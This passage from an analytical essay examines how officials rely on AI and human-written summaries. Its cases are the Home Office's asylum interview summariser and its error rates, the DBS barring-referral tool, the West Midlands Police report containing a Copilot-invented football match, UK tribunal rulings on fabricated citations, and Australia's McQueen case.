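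In the first review, 22 percent of the 203 summaries failed. If those were a random sample, the failure rate for all summaries would probably be between about 17 and 28 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The Home Office has not explained how it chose the 203. If specialists looked mainly at summaries that had worried somebody, the true rate could be well below 17 percent, and if they picked short and simple interviews, it could be above 28 percent.

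A more lenient count includes only the 30 summaries that failed the second review, or 15 percent of the 203, with a range of roughly 10 to 20 percent. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' view that both figures are significantly higher than the pilot's 9 percent. They are higher, but the specialists used different tests. In the pilot they removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information, whereas in the later checks they also judged whether a summary was useful. The tool may well be doing worse than in the pilot, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

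Caseworkers in the pilot never saw the 9 percent of summaries that the specialists rejected, but in daily use they do see such failures. If about 22 percent of summaries would fail a specialist's first review, a caseworker who handles 20 claims will see four or five of them.

Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries. This figure is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The campaigners assume about 70,000 in four months, based on an average of 17,515 cases "handled" each month. That looks too high, since Tuckett put the whole queue of claims awaiting a first decision at about 58,500 in October 2025, and the Home Office got it below 50,000 the next month. The percentage checked makes little difference when estimating the failure rate, because 203 randomly chosen summaries give nearly the same range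 whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. It matters much more to claimants, because checking 203 summaries does not help anyone whose faulty summary was not among them.

### How a summary could pass without the most important facts

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. One of these, relevance, measures whether the summary includes the interview's most important facts. But a low relevance score alone does not make a summary fail. It fails only if a specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency.

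A claimant might say that police arrested her at a protest and that she fled a month later. On page 38 of the transcript, she adds that officers came to her sister's house last spring and asked where she was. A summary that covered the arrest and escape but not the visit would be consistent with the transcript and a useful introduction to the case. But the visit may be the best evidence that the police are still looking for her, and the caseworker has to decide whether they are.

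A specialist could still decide that this summary wasn't useful without the visit and fail it, so some of the 45 failures may be due to omissions. But if specialists take "orientation" to mean a general idea of the claim, they would pass many summaries with serious gaps, and the 22 percent would understate the problem. The Home Office already has the relevance scores and could clear this up by publishing them.

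Its choice of criteria makes sense if caseworkers always read the transcript, because the summary is then only an introduction and needn't contain everything. But for a caseworker who reads only the summary, the relevance score matters most.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found 45 failures in a sample of 203, so caseworkers must have received many more faulty summaries than they reported. Illingworth reasonably concludes that the seven reports are better evidence of how the inbox is used than of how good the summaries are. Some caseworkers may have noticed a mistake and relied on the transcript without reporting it. Others may not have noticed, so the low number of reports is no reassurance that readers catch the errors.

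### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

Ministers say that caseworkers save 23 minutes on each transcript and still read all the evidence. Illingworth thinks these claims conflict. The Home Office measured the saving in time spent reviewing the transcript, so in his view the saving exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

He may be right about some caseworkers, but his conclusion does not follow from the figure. The Milan experiment suggested that people may read a little faster, without missing more, when they already know what a document is about. Reviewing a transcript can also include returning to it while writing the decision, and a summary could save some of that time even for a caseworker who had read every page. A caseworker could read a 50-page transcript in forty-nine minutes at about a page a minute, which is brisk but possible.

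Norris told Parliament what the rules require but presented no evidence of what caseworkers do in practice. In a monthly quality check, assessors judge whether the caseworker considered all the documents. They can see whether a decision refers to the interview, but not whether the caseworker read all of it. The check does not cover the summary.

The rule requires caseworkers to read the transcript, but Open Rights Group complains in its briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that they have no duty to check the summary against it. A caseworker who read the summary first and then read the transcript quickly would comply, but she might mainly notice the parts she expected.

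Tuckett's inspection gives some reason to suspect that caseworkers work less thoroughly to save time. Of the caseworkers who answered his survey, 84 percent believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main asylum offices was meeting its quality target. Inspectors found case files in which caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short. An internal review in autumn 2024 found the same practice and attributed it to time pressure. A caseworker who is too rushed to hear a claimant's full answer is unlikely to read the whole transcript carefully if a summary is available.

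His inspectors worked before the summaries were in general use, so the tool did not cause any of this. It could help if caseworkers spend the time they save on the difficult parts of a claim. But if managers set targets that assume the 23-minute saving, caseworkers will have to save that time whether or not they have finished reading the transcript.

Decisions have not become faster overall. According to EIN's account of the campaigners' analysis, caseworkers made about 42 percent fewer first decisions per month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29 percent longer. Staffing and the mix of claims affect both figures, so they don't show that the summaries slowed caseworkers down, but they do suggest that reading transcripts was not the main cause of delay.

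The inspector may look more closely at the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that his office asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspection topics for next year. The office pointed to its earlier finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool varied. That tool was probably the policy search tool, the only one of the two that all offices had during the inspection. The Home Office told WIRED that it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations.

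### What the Home Office tells asylum seekers

The Home Office did not tell claimants about the tool during the pilot and still does not. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found more generally that people often don't know when AI is used in a way that affects their rights.

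Claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see or correct the summary, so the best available check for omissions goes unused. The woman who said police had visited her sister would notice at once that the visit was missing, because she knows what she said and why it matters, whereas a caseworker or specialist has to read the transcript to find out.

There are arguments against showing every claimant the summary. Many would need an interpreter, and some would dispute the wording of a text that is not supposed to be evidence. If caseworkers really use it only to navigate the transcript, correcting it might delay the decision for little benefit. But telling claimants that the summary exists would take almost no effort, and their lawyers could then ask whether the caseworker had also read the transcript. EIN reported that barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group had concluded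 that parts of the Home Office's practice are probably unlawful, particularly where it leaves claimants uninformed.

A refused claimant can appeal, and her lawyer can then point to page 38. But by then she may have waited months for a hearing that a better summary or a fuller reading would have made unnecessary.

The Home Office refused a request for details of how it had evaluated its pilot. On June 8, 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on such disputes, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The ICO accepted that the exemptions for policy-making and for information provided in confidence applied.

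### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the official lists of almost 110,000 people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer certain workers who may pose a risk, and a caseworker reads the evidence and decides what to do next.

In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises these referrals. Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026) quotes much of it. The tool produces a PDF of key information and attaches it to the case when a caseworker first opens it. Each point has a citation to the document it came from, so a caseworker who doubts a sentence can click on its source. This is a clear advantage over the asylum summaries in the pilot.

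The tool uses three models. One captions images in the file, another supports a search for relevant passages, and a language model writes the summary from the passages found. Anything the search misses therefore never reaches the language model. The DBS also runs automated checks on whether each statement follows from the retrieved passages, but Illingworth points out that these checks cannot detect a page that the search missed. A summary could omit the most serious allegation in the file and still pass every check, with all its citations working.

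The service handles about 1,200 of these cases a month with a team of about 16, or three to four per caseworker each working day. Caseworkers who do nothing else have roughly two hours for each case, so they should be able to read many files in full. The DBS requires them to do so and states that they make all decisions as before. Illingworth goes too far when he describes the summary as a decision that the file isn't worth a person's time. Long files are more of a worry, because a summary saves the most time on them and a missing page is hardest to notice.

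The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure, although 140 cases would have been enough for a rough one.

Like the Home Office in its pilot report, the DBS names over-reliance as a risk. It tries to reduce that risk through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these measures mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. The cockpit experiments support him to some extent, since instructions to verify had no significant effect on Skitka's students. Mandatory review could work better if managers check that it happens, but the passages he quotes don't explain how they would check.

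| | Asylum summaries | Barring referral summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Interview transcript | All the evidence in a referral |
| References to the source | None in the pilot | A citation for each point |
| Known error figures | 9% removed in the pilot, 22% failed at first review after rollout | None published |
| Response to over-reliance | Rule that caseworkers read all the evidence | Mandatory review of the evidence, training and oversight |

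The two tools also differ in who is likely to discover an omission. According to the official DBS guide to referrals, caseworkers first assess whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person has worked or might work in a relevant job. Only cases that meet these criteria go further. If the DBS later intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, and the person has a strong reason to point out any mistake.

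If a caseworker closes a barring referral because the summary missed an allegation, the accused person will not complain. The employer who made the referral might, if it learns of the outcome and asks why. The first sign of the mistake could be that the person later harms a child. For this tool, checking a sample of the cases that caseworkers close at the first stage would be more informative than checking a sample of all summaries.

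### Britain's register of algorithms

The DBS record is on a public register where British government bodies describe the algorithms they use, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Neither asylum tool is on the register. As of October 2026 the Home Office had a single entry, about visitor visas, while the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered summarising tools. The Home Office says it began developing the asylum tools before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively.

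Under the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, whether a tool needs a record depends on how a department uses it. A program that converts handwritten documents to text for an archive does not need one, but the same program might need one if it processes application forms, because its mistakes could affect who succeeds. By that reasoning, a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the people who decide the claims clearly needs a record.

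Like the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions has been slow. In February 2025 it refused to release its list of AI tools due to go on the register, saying it intended to publish the information later, according to an ICO decision.

Asylum seekers and their lawyers would learn from a register entry that the tool exists and what the Home Office thinks could go wrong with it, but they might not learn how often it does go wrong. The DBS registered its tool without an error rate. Of the two tools, only the Home Office's has error rates, and it is not on the register.

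## Senior officials who answered for reports containing AI inventions

AI can mislead a supervisor who never uses it. At West Midlands Police, a British firm of immigration solicitors and Tromsø municipality in Norway, a subordinate used AI and a supervisor passed the work on without checking it properly. In both British cases, the person who presented the work had to answer for it.

The head of inspections would be in the same position if she had approved a report in which her inspector included a chatbot's answer about the care home's history. Unlike the experiments, these cases involve real sign-offs and real careers. But the subordinates used AI to find facts and legal cases rather than to summarise a report, and the AI's mistakes were inventions, which are easier to catch than omissions.

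### How an imaginary match entered a police report

On November 6, 2025, Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played Maccabi Tel Aviv without any visiting supporters. Three weeks earlier, the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, had advised Villa not to give Maccabi supporters any tickets. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, identifies West Midlands Police's advice as the main influence on the group's decision.

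The prime minister criticised the ban and Israeli politicians denounced it as antisemitic, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The home secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the police's evidence. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), he found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation, but he listed eight inaccuracies in a written report that the force gave the group for a meeting on October 24.

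The first was a statement that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham on November 9, 2023. There was no such match. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against Chelsea, and Mann had attended it.

The imaginary match came from Microsoft Copilot. Craig Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable, later explained in a letter to the committee how it had spread. British police planning a large event appoint a gold commander for strategy, a silver commander for tactics and bronze commanders for particular operations.

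| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 5 | The intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander received the result by email and noted it in the tactical plan. |
| September 17 | The intelligence manager briefed the first gold meeting on the match. |
| October 23 | The silver commander's written report for the advisory group included the match. |

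Each document seems to have repeated the last one faithfully, so reviewers could have found the mistake only by checking the claim against a source outside the force. Mann pointed out that if Maccabi had played in London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have had a report on the match, and a proper intelligence report would have drawn on it. Guildford told MPs he believed nobody had asked the Metropolitan Police because the match was irrelevant. He may have been right that it was irrelevant, but reviewers are especially likely to leave a fact unchecked when it looks like harmless background.

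The staff searched for the match because the national football policing system had no record of Maccabi playing in Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that officers file match reports there if anything notable happens. The lack of reports therefore suggested that Maccabi's earlier visits had passed without serious trouble. Instead of reporting that, the staff kept searching until they had a match to include.

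Cooke found that the silver commander wrote the report with approval "from the most senior level of the force". The bronze commander for intelligence took no part, and some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure. The most senior people had less reason than a football intelligence specialist to know whom Maccabi had played, so they were badly placed to catch the invention.

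### What the chief constable told Parliament

Guildford had the report reviewed before he first appeared in front of the Home Affairs Committee on December 1. He admitted that the match was wrong and said he had been told it came from "social media scraping". When Paul Kohler, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested that the force had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all."

The following week, The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* reported the exchange, so Guildford had good reason to find out what had happened before the committee called him back on January 6, 2026. He brought a note on the subject. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said "We do not use AI" and that someone had googled the match. When the chair asked whether this meant Google's AI function, he answered that he had been told it was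 just a Google search. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, sitting beside him, also said that AI was not used.

Guildford learned about Copilot three days later, on January 9, while the force was responding to the inspectors. He wrote to the committee on January 12 to offer a "profound apology", as quoted in The Spectator Australia. A football officer had done a Google search, as Guildford had said, but the intelligence manager had also used Copilot.

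The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. It saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to him or O'Hara, but other people in the force knew about it by January 6. The MPs found that Guildford had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" by not looking into the evidence himself after they had specifically asked him about AI.

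At this point he was much like a supervisor who has only a summary. He had a short, incorrect account of what his staff had done, and he repeated it to Parliament. He could have checked it without any knowledge of AI by asking who had searched for the match, speaking to that person and asking to see the result, which was in an email to the silver commander.

Guildford did speak to the officer behind another disputed part of the report, about violence in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax there in November 2024. A chief inspector had discussed the violence with Dutch commanders in an online meeting on October 1. Guildford met him before the first hearing and told MPs that he believed the chief inspector's account. But the Dutch police disputed much of what the force had written, and nobody could establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said, because nobody had recorded the meeting and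 the chief inspector had disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email eight days later. Talking to a subordinate gives a supervisor a useful account of what happened, but it doesn't replace a record.

### What followed for Guildford and the force

On January 14, the day the inspectorate published Cooke's findings, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told the House of Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). She could not dismiss him. The region's elected police and crime commissioner had that power but wanted to read the MPs' report first, according to Al-Monitor. Guildford left within a week. He received £57,800 on his departure (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*, 2026).

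It is hard to say how much AI contributed to his fall. He was also under pressure over the ban itself, the claims about Amsterdam and the force's failure to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban. He might have kept his job despite the invented football match if he had given MPs the right explanation on December 1.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, has since divided the blame more finely. In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating five people. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct, the most serious category, by three of them:

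- Guildford may have failed to ensure "the highest level of scrutiny" over the report.
- A senior officer who led the writing allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate.
- A staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. These are allegations, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow. Still, they show that people at the top of an organisation can be held responsible as well as the person who used the tool.

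The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban may achieve little by itself, since the committee's evidence suggests that the intelligence manager's use of Copilot was already unauthorised. The inspectorate's full report, published in September, recommends that chief constables ensure robust quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that staff prepare with AI, and that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used it. With a declaration on September 5, everyone who later relied on the intelligence would have known that the match needed checking, but the intelligence manager would have had to be willing to make one.

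### Lawyers who answer for their staff

British judges have gone further than the MPs in spelling out what a supervisor must do. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) concerns two immigration cases in which lawyers cited court rulings that did not exist. ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country.)

In one of these cases, a solicitor's firm filed 20 pages of legal argument, and the judge could not find four of the authorities it cited. The solicitor's brother had written the document. The solicitor first described him as a part-time trainee and later as a "very junior caseworker", and accepted that it relied on AI-generated citations. The solicitor had not checked the document, and he believed that his staff could not use AI at work. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI.

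The solicitor told the tribunal that another employee would have completed the claim form and signed it in his name. The tribunal still held him responsible because he was the qualified lawyer in charge of the case. When the humanities grants were cancelled, DOGE similarly put the acting chair's name on letters he had not written. But the acting chair had been overruled, whereas the solicitor could have read what his firm was about to file.

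The judges said the case was "principally about supervision", and that it was "neither here nor there" whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors. A supervisor must make sure that someone checks the document and that only accurate work goes to the tribunal. Supervisors must also warn their staff about using general AI tools for legal research. The judges criticised this supervisor for giving the work to someone so junior, and for keeping such poor records that he could not say how many other cases his brother had worked on.

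The tribunal also held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is "likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who fails to check their own. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help the junior learn. The tribunal referred the solicitor to his professional regulator.

Two barristers' summary of the ruling shows how easily such a comparison can change. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026) lists among its main points that the supervisor is likely to be more culpable than "the junior fee-earner themselves", but the judges had compared the supervisor with a lawyer who is careless about his own work. The barristers state the comparison correctly further down, but a reader who stopped at the main points would get it slightly wrong.

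The ruling implies that delegating a task is no excuse for failing to check it. This does not mean that, in the police case, Guildford was more to blame than the intelligence manager, who knew that the match had come from Copilot and could have said so at any time.

The ruling binds lawyers, and a chief constable cannot check every line written by thousands of staff and still run the force. But a leader should check some documents more closely than others. Guildford himself described this one as eight or nine pages long, and it concerned a decision that the prime minister had publicly attacked. By January, MPs had also told him which sentence was false and how they suspected it had got there. A supervisor's routine checks may reasonably be light, but they should become much more thorough once someone raises a specific doubt.

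The other immigration case suggests why denials of AI use are often unreliable. An adviser told the tribunal "unequivocally" that nobody had used a language model to draft his appeal. After checking his browsing history, he could explain the false case only by guessing that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" without noticing. When the tribunal's judges asked Google's AI about the case, the answers named different judges depending on how the question was phrased, all of whom had been sitting in the right court at the time. An official who assures a committee that a subordinate "just did a Google search" has therefore not ruled out AI.

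The adviser also admitted to using ChatGPT to summarise Home Office decision letters for clients. The judges warned that this breached confidentiality and mentioned Microsoft Copilot as a closed tool that could summarise documents without that risk. Copilot also generated the fictitious West Ham match. A tool can keep papers confidential and still give false answers, so a department's approval of it on security grounds is not evidence of its accuracy.

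Lawyers who apply to the Upper Tribunal for judicial review must now sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point they are making. Someone can check the first two in a minute by searching a legal database, but has to read the case to check the third.

In 2025, Tromsø municipality issued a report on school closures that cited nonexistent sources. Anyone could have caught this by looking up the references before the report went out, even without knowing much about schools. If the sources had been real but had not supported the report's claims, a supervisor would have had to read them to find out.

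### Whether AI or weak review was to blame

The judges did not care whether a trainee or ChatGPT made the mistake, which raises the question of how much difference the AI made. In the police case, the invented match probably had little to do with the ban. When the gold meeting heard about it on September 17, the force was still planning to host Maccabi's supporters. It changed its mind after the conversation with the Dutch police on October 1. The advisory group made its decision on October 16 after oral briefings, and Cooke established that these did not mention the match.

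The written report that included the match came eight days after that decision. The IOPC says the report "underpinned" the ban, which is true only in the limited sense that the group's chair intended to use it to reconsider the question, and the ban stayed in place. Cooke adds that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

Most of the other errors concerned Amsterdam, and several mattered more than the match because they made Maccabi's supporters look unusually dangerous. Cooke compared the report's claims with Dutch records and interviews:

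| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 as the figure for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver, and fans damaged other vehicles |
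| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Some of these claims may also have come from AI. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam, but it does not identify them all. At least one error seems to have been human. Nobody rang Amsterdam to check the figure of 5,000 officers, which Guildford testified was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many the Dutch would have needed over several days.

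Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. Officers expected trouble from Maccabi's supporters, so they did little to question claims that fitted that expectation. This resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in one of their Dutch experiments, except that the officers seem to have been as uncritical of their own estimates as of Copilot's answers.

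The advisory group could have stopped some of this but did not press the police hard enough. On October 9 its chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans. The gold commander's reply the next day contained several of the false claims about Amsterdam, and the longer report that followed contained more. The committee thinks the group gave the police an opportunity to "further harden their evidence". A supervisor who asks for a fuller justification may get more text instead of more evidence, and a subordinate with a chatbot can produce that text in seconds.

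The force also left out important information, though this drew less attention than the imaginary match. In early September it received intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visiting fans. The committee found that the police still focused heavily on the danger from the fans when they presented their case. MPs learned of the intelligence from a newspaper on the day of the second hearing. When they asked why they had not been told earlier, Guildford said they had not specifically requested that detail before.

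These omissions and errors do not prove that the ban was wrong. Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk, and Hobbs (2026), in *Viewpoint*, argues that the ban was harsh but justifiable despite the faulty intelligence. Whether a decision based on faulty advice is lawful is a separate question.

The force's own auditors found some evidence that its review was weak in other areas too. In *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026), the head of internal audit lists poor record keeping and insufficiently robust quality reviews by managers as continuing problems, and says the main themes had changed little since the year before. But her team did not audit the football operation, two thirds of its 27 completed audits had good results, and she concluded that the force's controls were generally working. The audit therefore gives only slight support to the view that weak review came first.

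Weak review explains more of the police failure than AI does. Without Copilot, the report would not have included the West Ham match or perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam, but it would probably still have inflated the number of officers and left out the threat. A proper review would have removed the match after one call to the Metropolitan Police, whether a person or an AI had invented it.

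AI did make the reviewers' job harder. Without a chatbot, an officer who found nothing in the national system might have written that he could find no recent match. Copilot supplied an opponent, a competition and a date, details that normally suggest somebody has looked something up. Supervisors who judge a report partly by how specific it is can no longer rely on that.

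## When the law lets a minister decide on a summary: the McQueen case

Joseph McQueen took Australia's immigration minister to court for relying on a summary without reading the documents behind it. Nobody had found a mistake in the summary, whereas the police and the solicitor had to answer for documents that contained false statements. Officials wrote the summary without AI, but the minister was in much the same position as a supervisor who reads an AI summary and never opens the report.

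### The minister's 28 pages

McQueen, an American citizen and former marine, had lived in Australia for about 22 years when he went to prison for drug offences in 2019. The law required the government to cancel his visa, but the minister could restore it if satisfied that there was "another reason" to do so. McQueen wrote to explain why he should stay, saying he feared that he, his partner and their children would face racism and isolation in the United States. The file came to 213 pages and included letters of support, course certificates and medical information. One document recorded that the parole board had agreed to release him because it did not consider him too great a danger to the public.

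Alex Hawke, the minister, could have let an official decide, and McQueen could then have appealed to a tribunal that considers such cases afresh. Hawke chose to decide himself, which ruled out that appeal. The case does not seem politically sensitive, and Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, writes that a cynic might suspect him of deciding it personally to prevent an appeal. Boughey, a public law scholar who has worked in government, hopes that this was not his reason.

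In April 2021 the department sent Hawke a 13-page submission summarising the case (with references to the file), 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing McQueen, and the whole file. In the roughly 30 hours before his answer arrived, Hawke also travelled from Canberra to Sydney. The answer was a photograph of a ring binder on somebody's lap in a car, open at a page he had signed. He had signed beside the "sign here" stickers and changed nothing in the draft.

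The reasons Hawke adopted stated that he had considered McQueen's arguments and documents. But the first judge to hear the case found that he had read only the submission and the draft reasons, and the government eventually stopped disputing this. The High Court of Australia said in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) that Hawke's statement should no longer be accepted as accurate, but the inaccuracy alone did not win McQueen his case.

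### The argument about persuasion

Two courts ruled for McQueen. Justice Colvin, who heard the case first, rejected McQueen's claim that Hawke had rubber-stamped the department's decision, but held that Hawke had not properly considered what McQueen wrote. Three appeal judges of the Federal Court agreed in 2022.

They reasoned that McQueen was trying to persuade as well as to supply facts, and that once Hawke chose to decide personally, he was the person McQueen had to persuade. A minister who reads only a summary learns which points an official thought worth repeating, in the official's words and order. The minister may be unmoved because the official who wrote the summary was unmoved. Without a tribunal appeal, McQueen would never get a chance to explain or add to what he had written.

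The appeal judges gave examples from the file. Asked about the risk that he would reoffend, McQueen had written by hand that nothing in the world was more important than raising his children. The judges thought a reader might form a different impression from seeing this in his handwriting. He and his partner had also repeated their pleas, and a summary normally cuts repetition. *To Cut a Long Story Short* (McClure and Theodorakakos, 2025) reports that the summary also left out his handwritten letter to the parole board. The judges accepted that the letter had made an impact on the board, and they called the summary "rather bland".

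This is a good argument when a decision turns on a personal plea, but it is hard to turn into a workable rule. The appeal judges accepted that a minister need not read every word and could give some documents less attention than others. The High Court pointed out that they never made clear how much reading would be enough. A minister who leafed through the file for ten minutes might satisfy them and still understand McQueen's situation less well than one who studied a good summary.

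### What the High Court decided

All seven High Court judges ruled for the government in April 2024, five in one judgment and two, Jagot and Beech-Jones, in another. The five held that a minister may read a summary "and nothing more" if the material is suitable for summarising and the summary is accurate and gives a full account of the material's essential content.

The judges reasoned that departments outlast their ministers, and that Parliament gives ministers powers on the understanding that their departments will help. They quoted Lord Diplock, a British judge, who had written that civil servants' collective knowledge and expertise "is to be treated as the minister's own knowledge". Staff can therefore sort, prioritise and summarise papers without taking the decision away from the minister.

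The judges found nothing in the visa law that demanded more. The law obliged Hawke to consider McQueen's arguments but did not specify how he should learn what they were. The judges thought the lack of a tribunal appeal made no difference.

The judges accepted that the originals might have given Hawke a different impression. But any summary loses some of the "full sense and content" of its source, so this loss could not by itself make the decision unlawful. McQueen's lawyers had not argued that the summary was wrong or had failed to convey the force of any substantive argument.

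Jagot and Beech-Jones added that the person challenging a decision has to identify what the minister missed and why it mattered. They listed several things that are not enough:

- A point that the summary left out, without regard to its importance.
- Fine differences of emphasis or degree.
- Different wording.
- A change of form, such as typing in place of handwriting.
- Some loss of tone or emotional impact.

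That list covers most of what had troubled the lower courts. The letter to the parole board is harder to dismiss, but the five judges treated its contents as further, inessential detail.

McClure and Theodorakakos think the High Court gave too much weight to efficiency. They argue that a minister has more reason to read a person's own words when that person has no further appeal. This is a convincing argument about how Hawke should have behaved, but the High Court was deciding what Parliament had required of him, and its reading of the statute is also reasonable.

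### Where the permission ends

Parliament can pass a law requiring a minister to read a particular document. If the department asks a minister to look at a document, the minister must at least consider doing so. The submission to Hawke referred to the file, and nobody suggested that he had failed to consider opening it. Jagot and Beech-Jones were more lenient, holding that McQueen would not have won merely by showing that Hawke never considered opening the file.

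A summary also cannot replace some documents. In Tickner v Chapman, a 1995 case about a minister's power to protect Aboriginal sites, the chief judge thought some submissions could be summarised well but that a minister would have to read others personally, such as one containing photographs. The High Court also repeated a warning from a 2017 case that a summary may be inappropriate if it removes the force of an argument, so a little of the lower courts' reasoning about persuasion survives.

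The most important limit, on omissions, comes from Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend, the 1986 case on which the High Court mainly relied. A minister had to decide whether to recommend a grant of land to Aboriginal people. A mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct an official report's account of how the grant would affect it, but the department's summary for the new minister left the correction out. The High Court held his decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs wrote that a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits "a material fact which he is bound to consider" has not decided according to law, unless the fact is insignificant. Justice Brennan added that the minister's "ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision".

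The minister therefore bears the risk of a bad summary, even from a department that has always been reliable. But not every omission counts, because Brennan limited the duty to the facts that give a matter its "shape and substance". People can disagree about which facts those are.

Suppose, in the case of the care home report, that a statute required the head of inspections to consider the evidence on staffing before she renewed the home's licence, and the summary did not mention that nobody had visited at night. A family could argue that the finding on night staffing depends on this fact, and the department could reply that it is a detail of the inspector's method. The family would probably have the better argument if safety at night was central to the renewal, but after McQueen it could not be sure of winning.

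### The English and American cases

English judges reached a similar result in *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health* (2005), which concerned a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety. Professor Ernst, a leading expert, opposed the ban and had published a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones). The sellers argued that ministers had approved the ban without knowing this.

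According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, the lower court had held that a minister legally knows whatever the responsible civil servants know, even if they never pass it on. The Court of Appeal rejected this, holding that ministers need not know every detail but must know enough to take account of everything legally relevant. The sellers still lost, because the minister who signed the order on medicines had learned of Ernst's disagreement and received a summary of his objections.

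In practice, the Court of Appeal's view is closer than it seems to Lord Diplock's statement that civil servants' knowledge counts as the minister's. The Australian judges used his statement to explain why ministers may rely on staff, and they also held ministers responsible for what the staff leave out. A government in either country cannot successfully defend a decision just by showing that the missing fact was in the department's files.

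The English judges were also uneasy about relying on a summary themselves. The government had described its briefing to the minister without producing it, and the sellers had accepted the description. The judges said they would have required the briefing itself, because what an honest witness makes of a document is "frequently not what the court makes of it".

The US Supreme Court seemed to take a stricter line in 1936, in Morgan v. United States. Livestock traders in Kansas City complained that the secretary of agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Hughes used "hear" to mean that the secretary had to consider and appraise the evidence, which subordinates could first take, sift and analyse. The statute in that case also required a full hearing, which the Australian visa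 law did not.

When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Supreme Court made the rule much harder to enforce. Lawyers had questioned the secretary about how he studied the record and his discussions with staff. The justices said the questioning should not have happened, because courts should not normally probe how an official reached a decision. So an American in McQueen's position might never find out what the official had read. The protection is not absolute, though. Lawyers questioned the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities under oath about the cancelled grants.

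### Would the rule cover an AI summary that nobody had checked?

None of these judgments concerns AI, so applying them to an AI summary is an inference. Suppose a language model had written Hawke's 13 pages and no official had compared them with the file.

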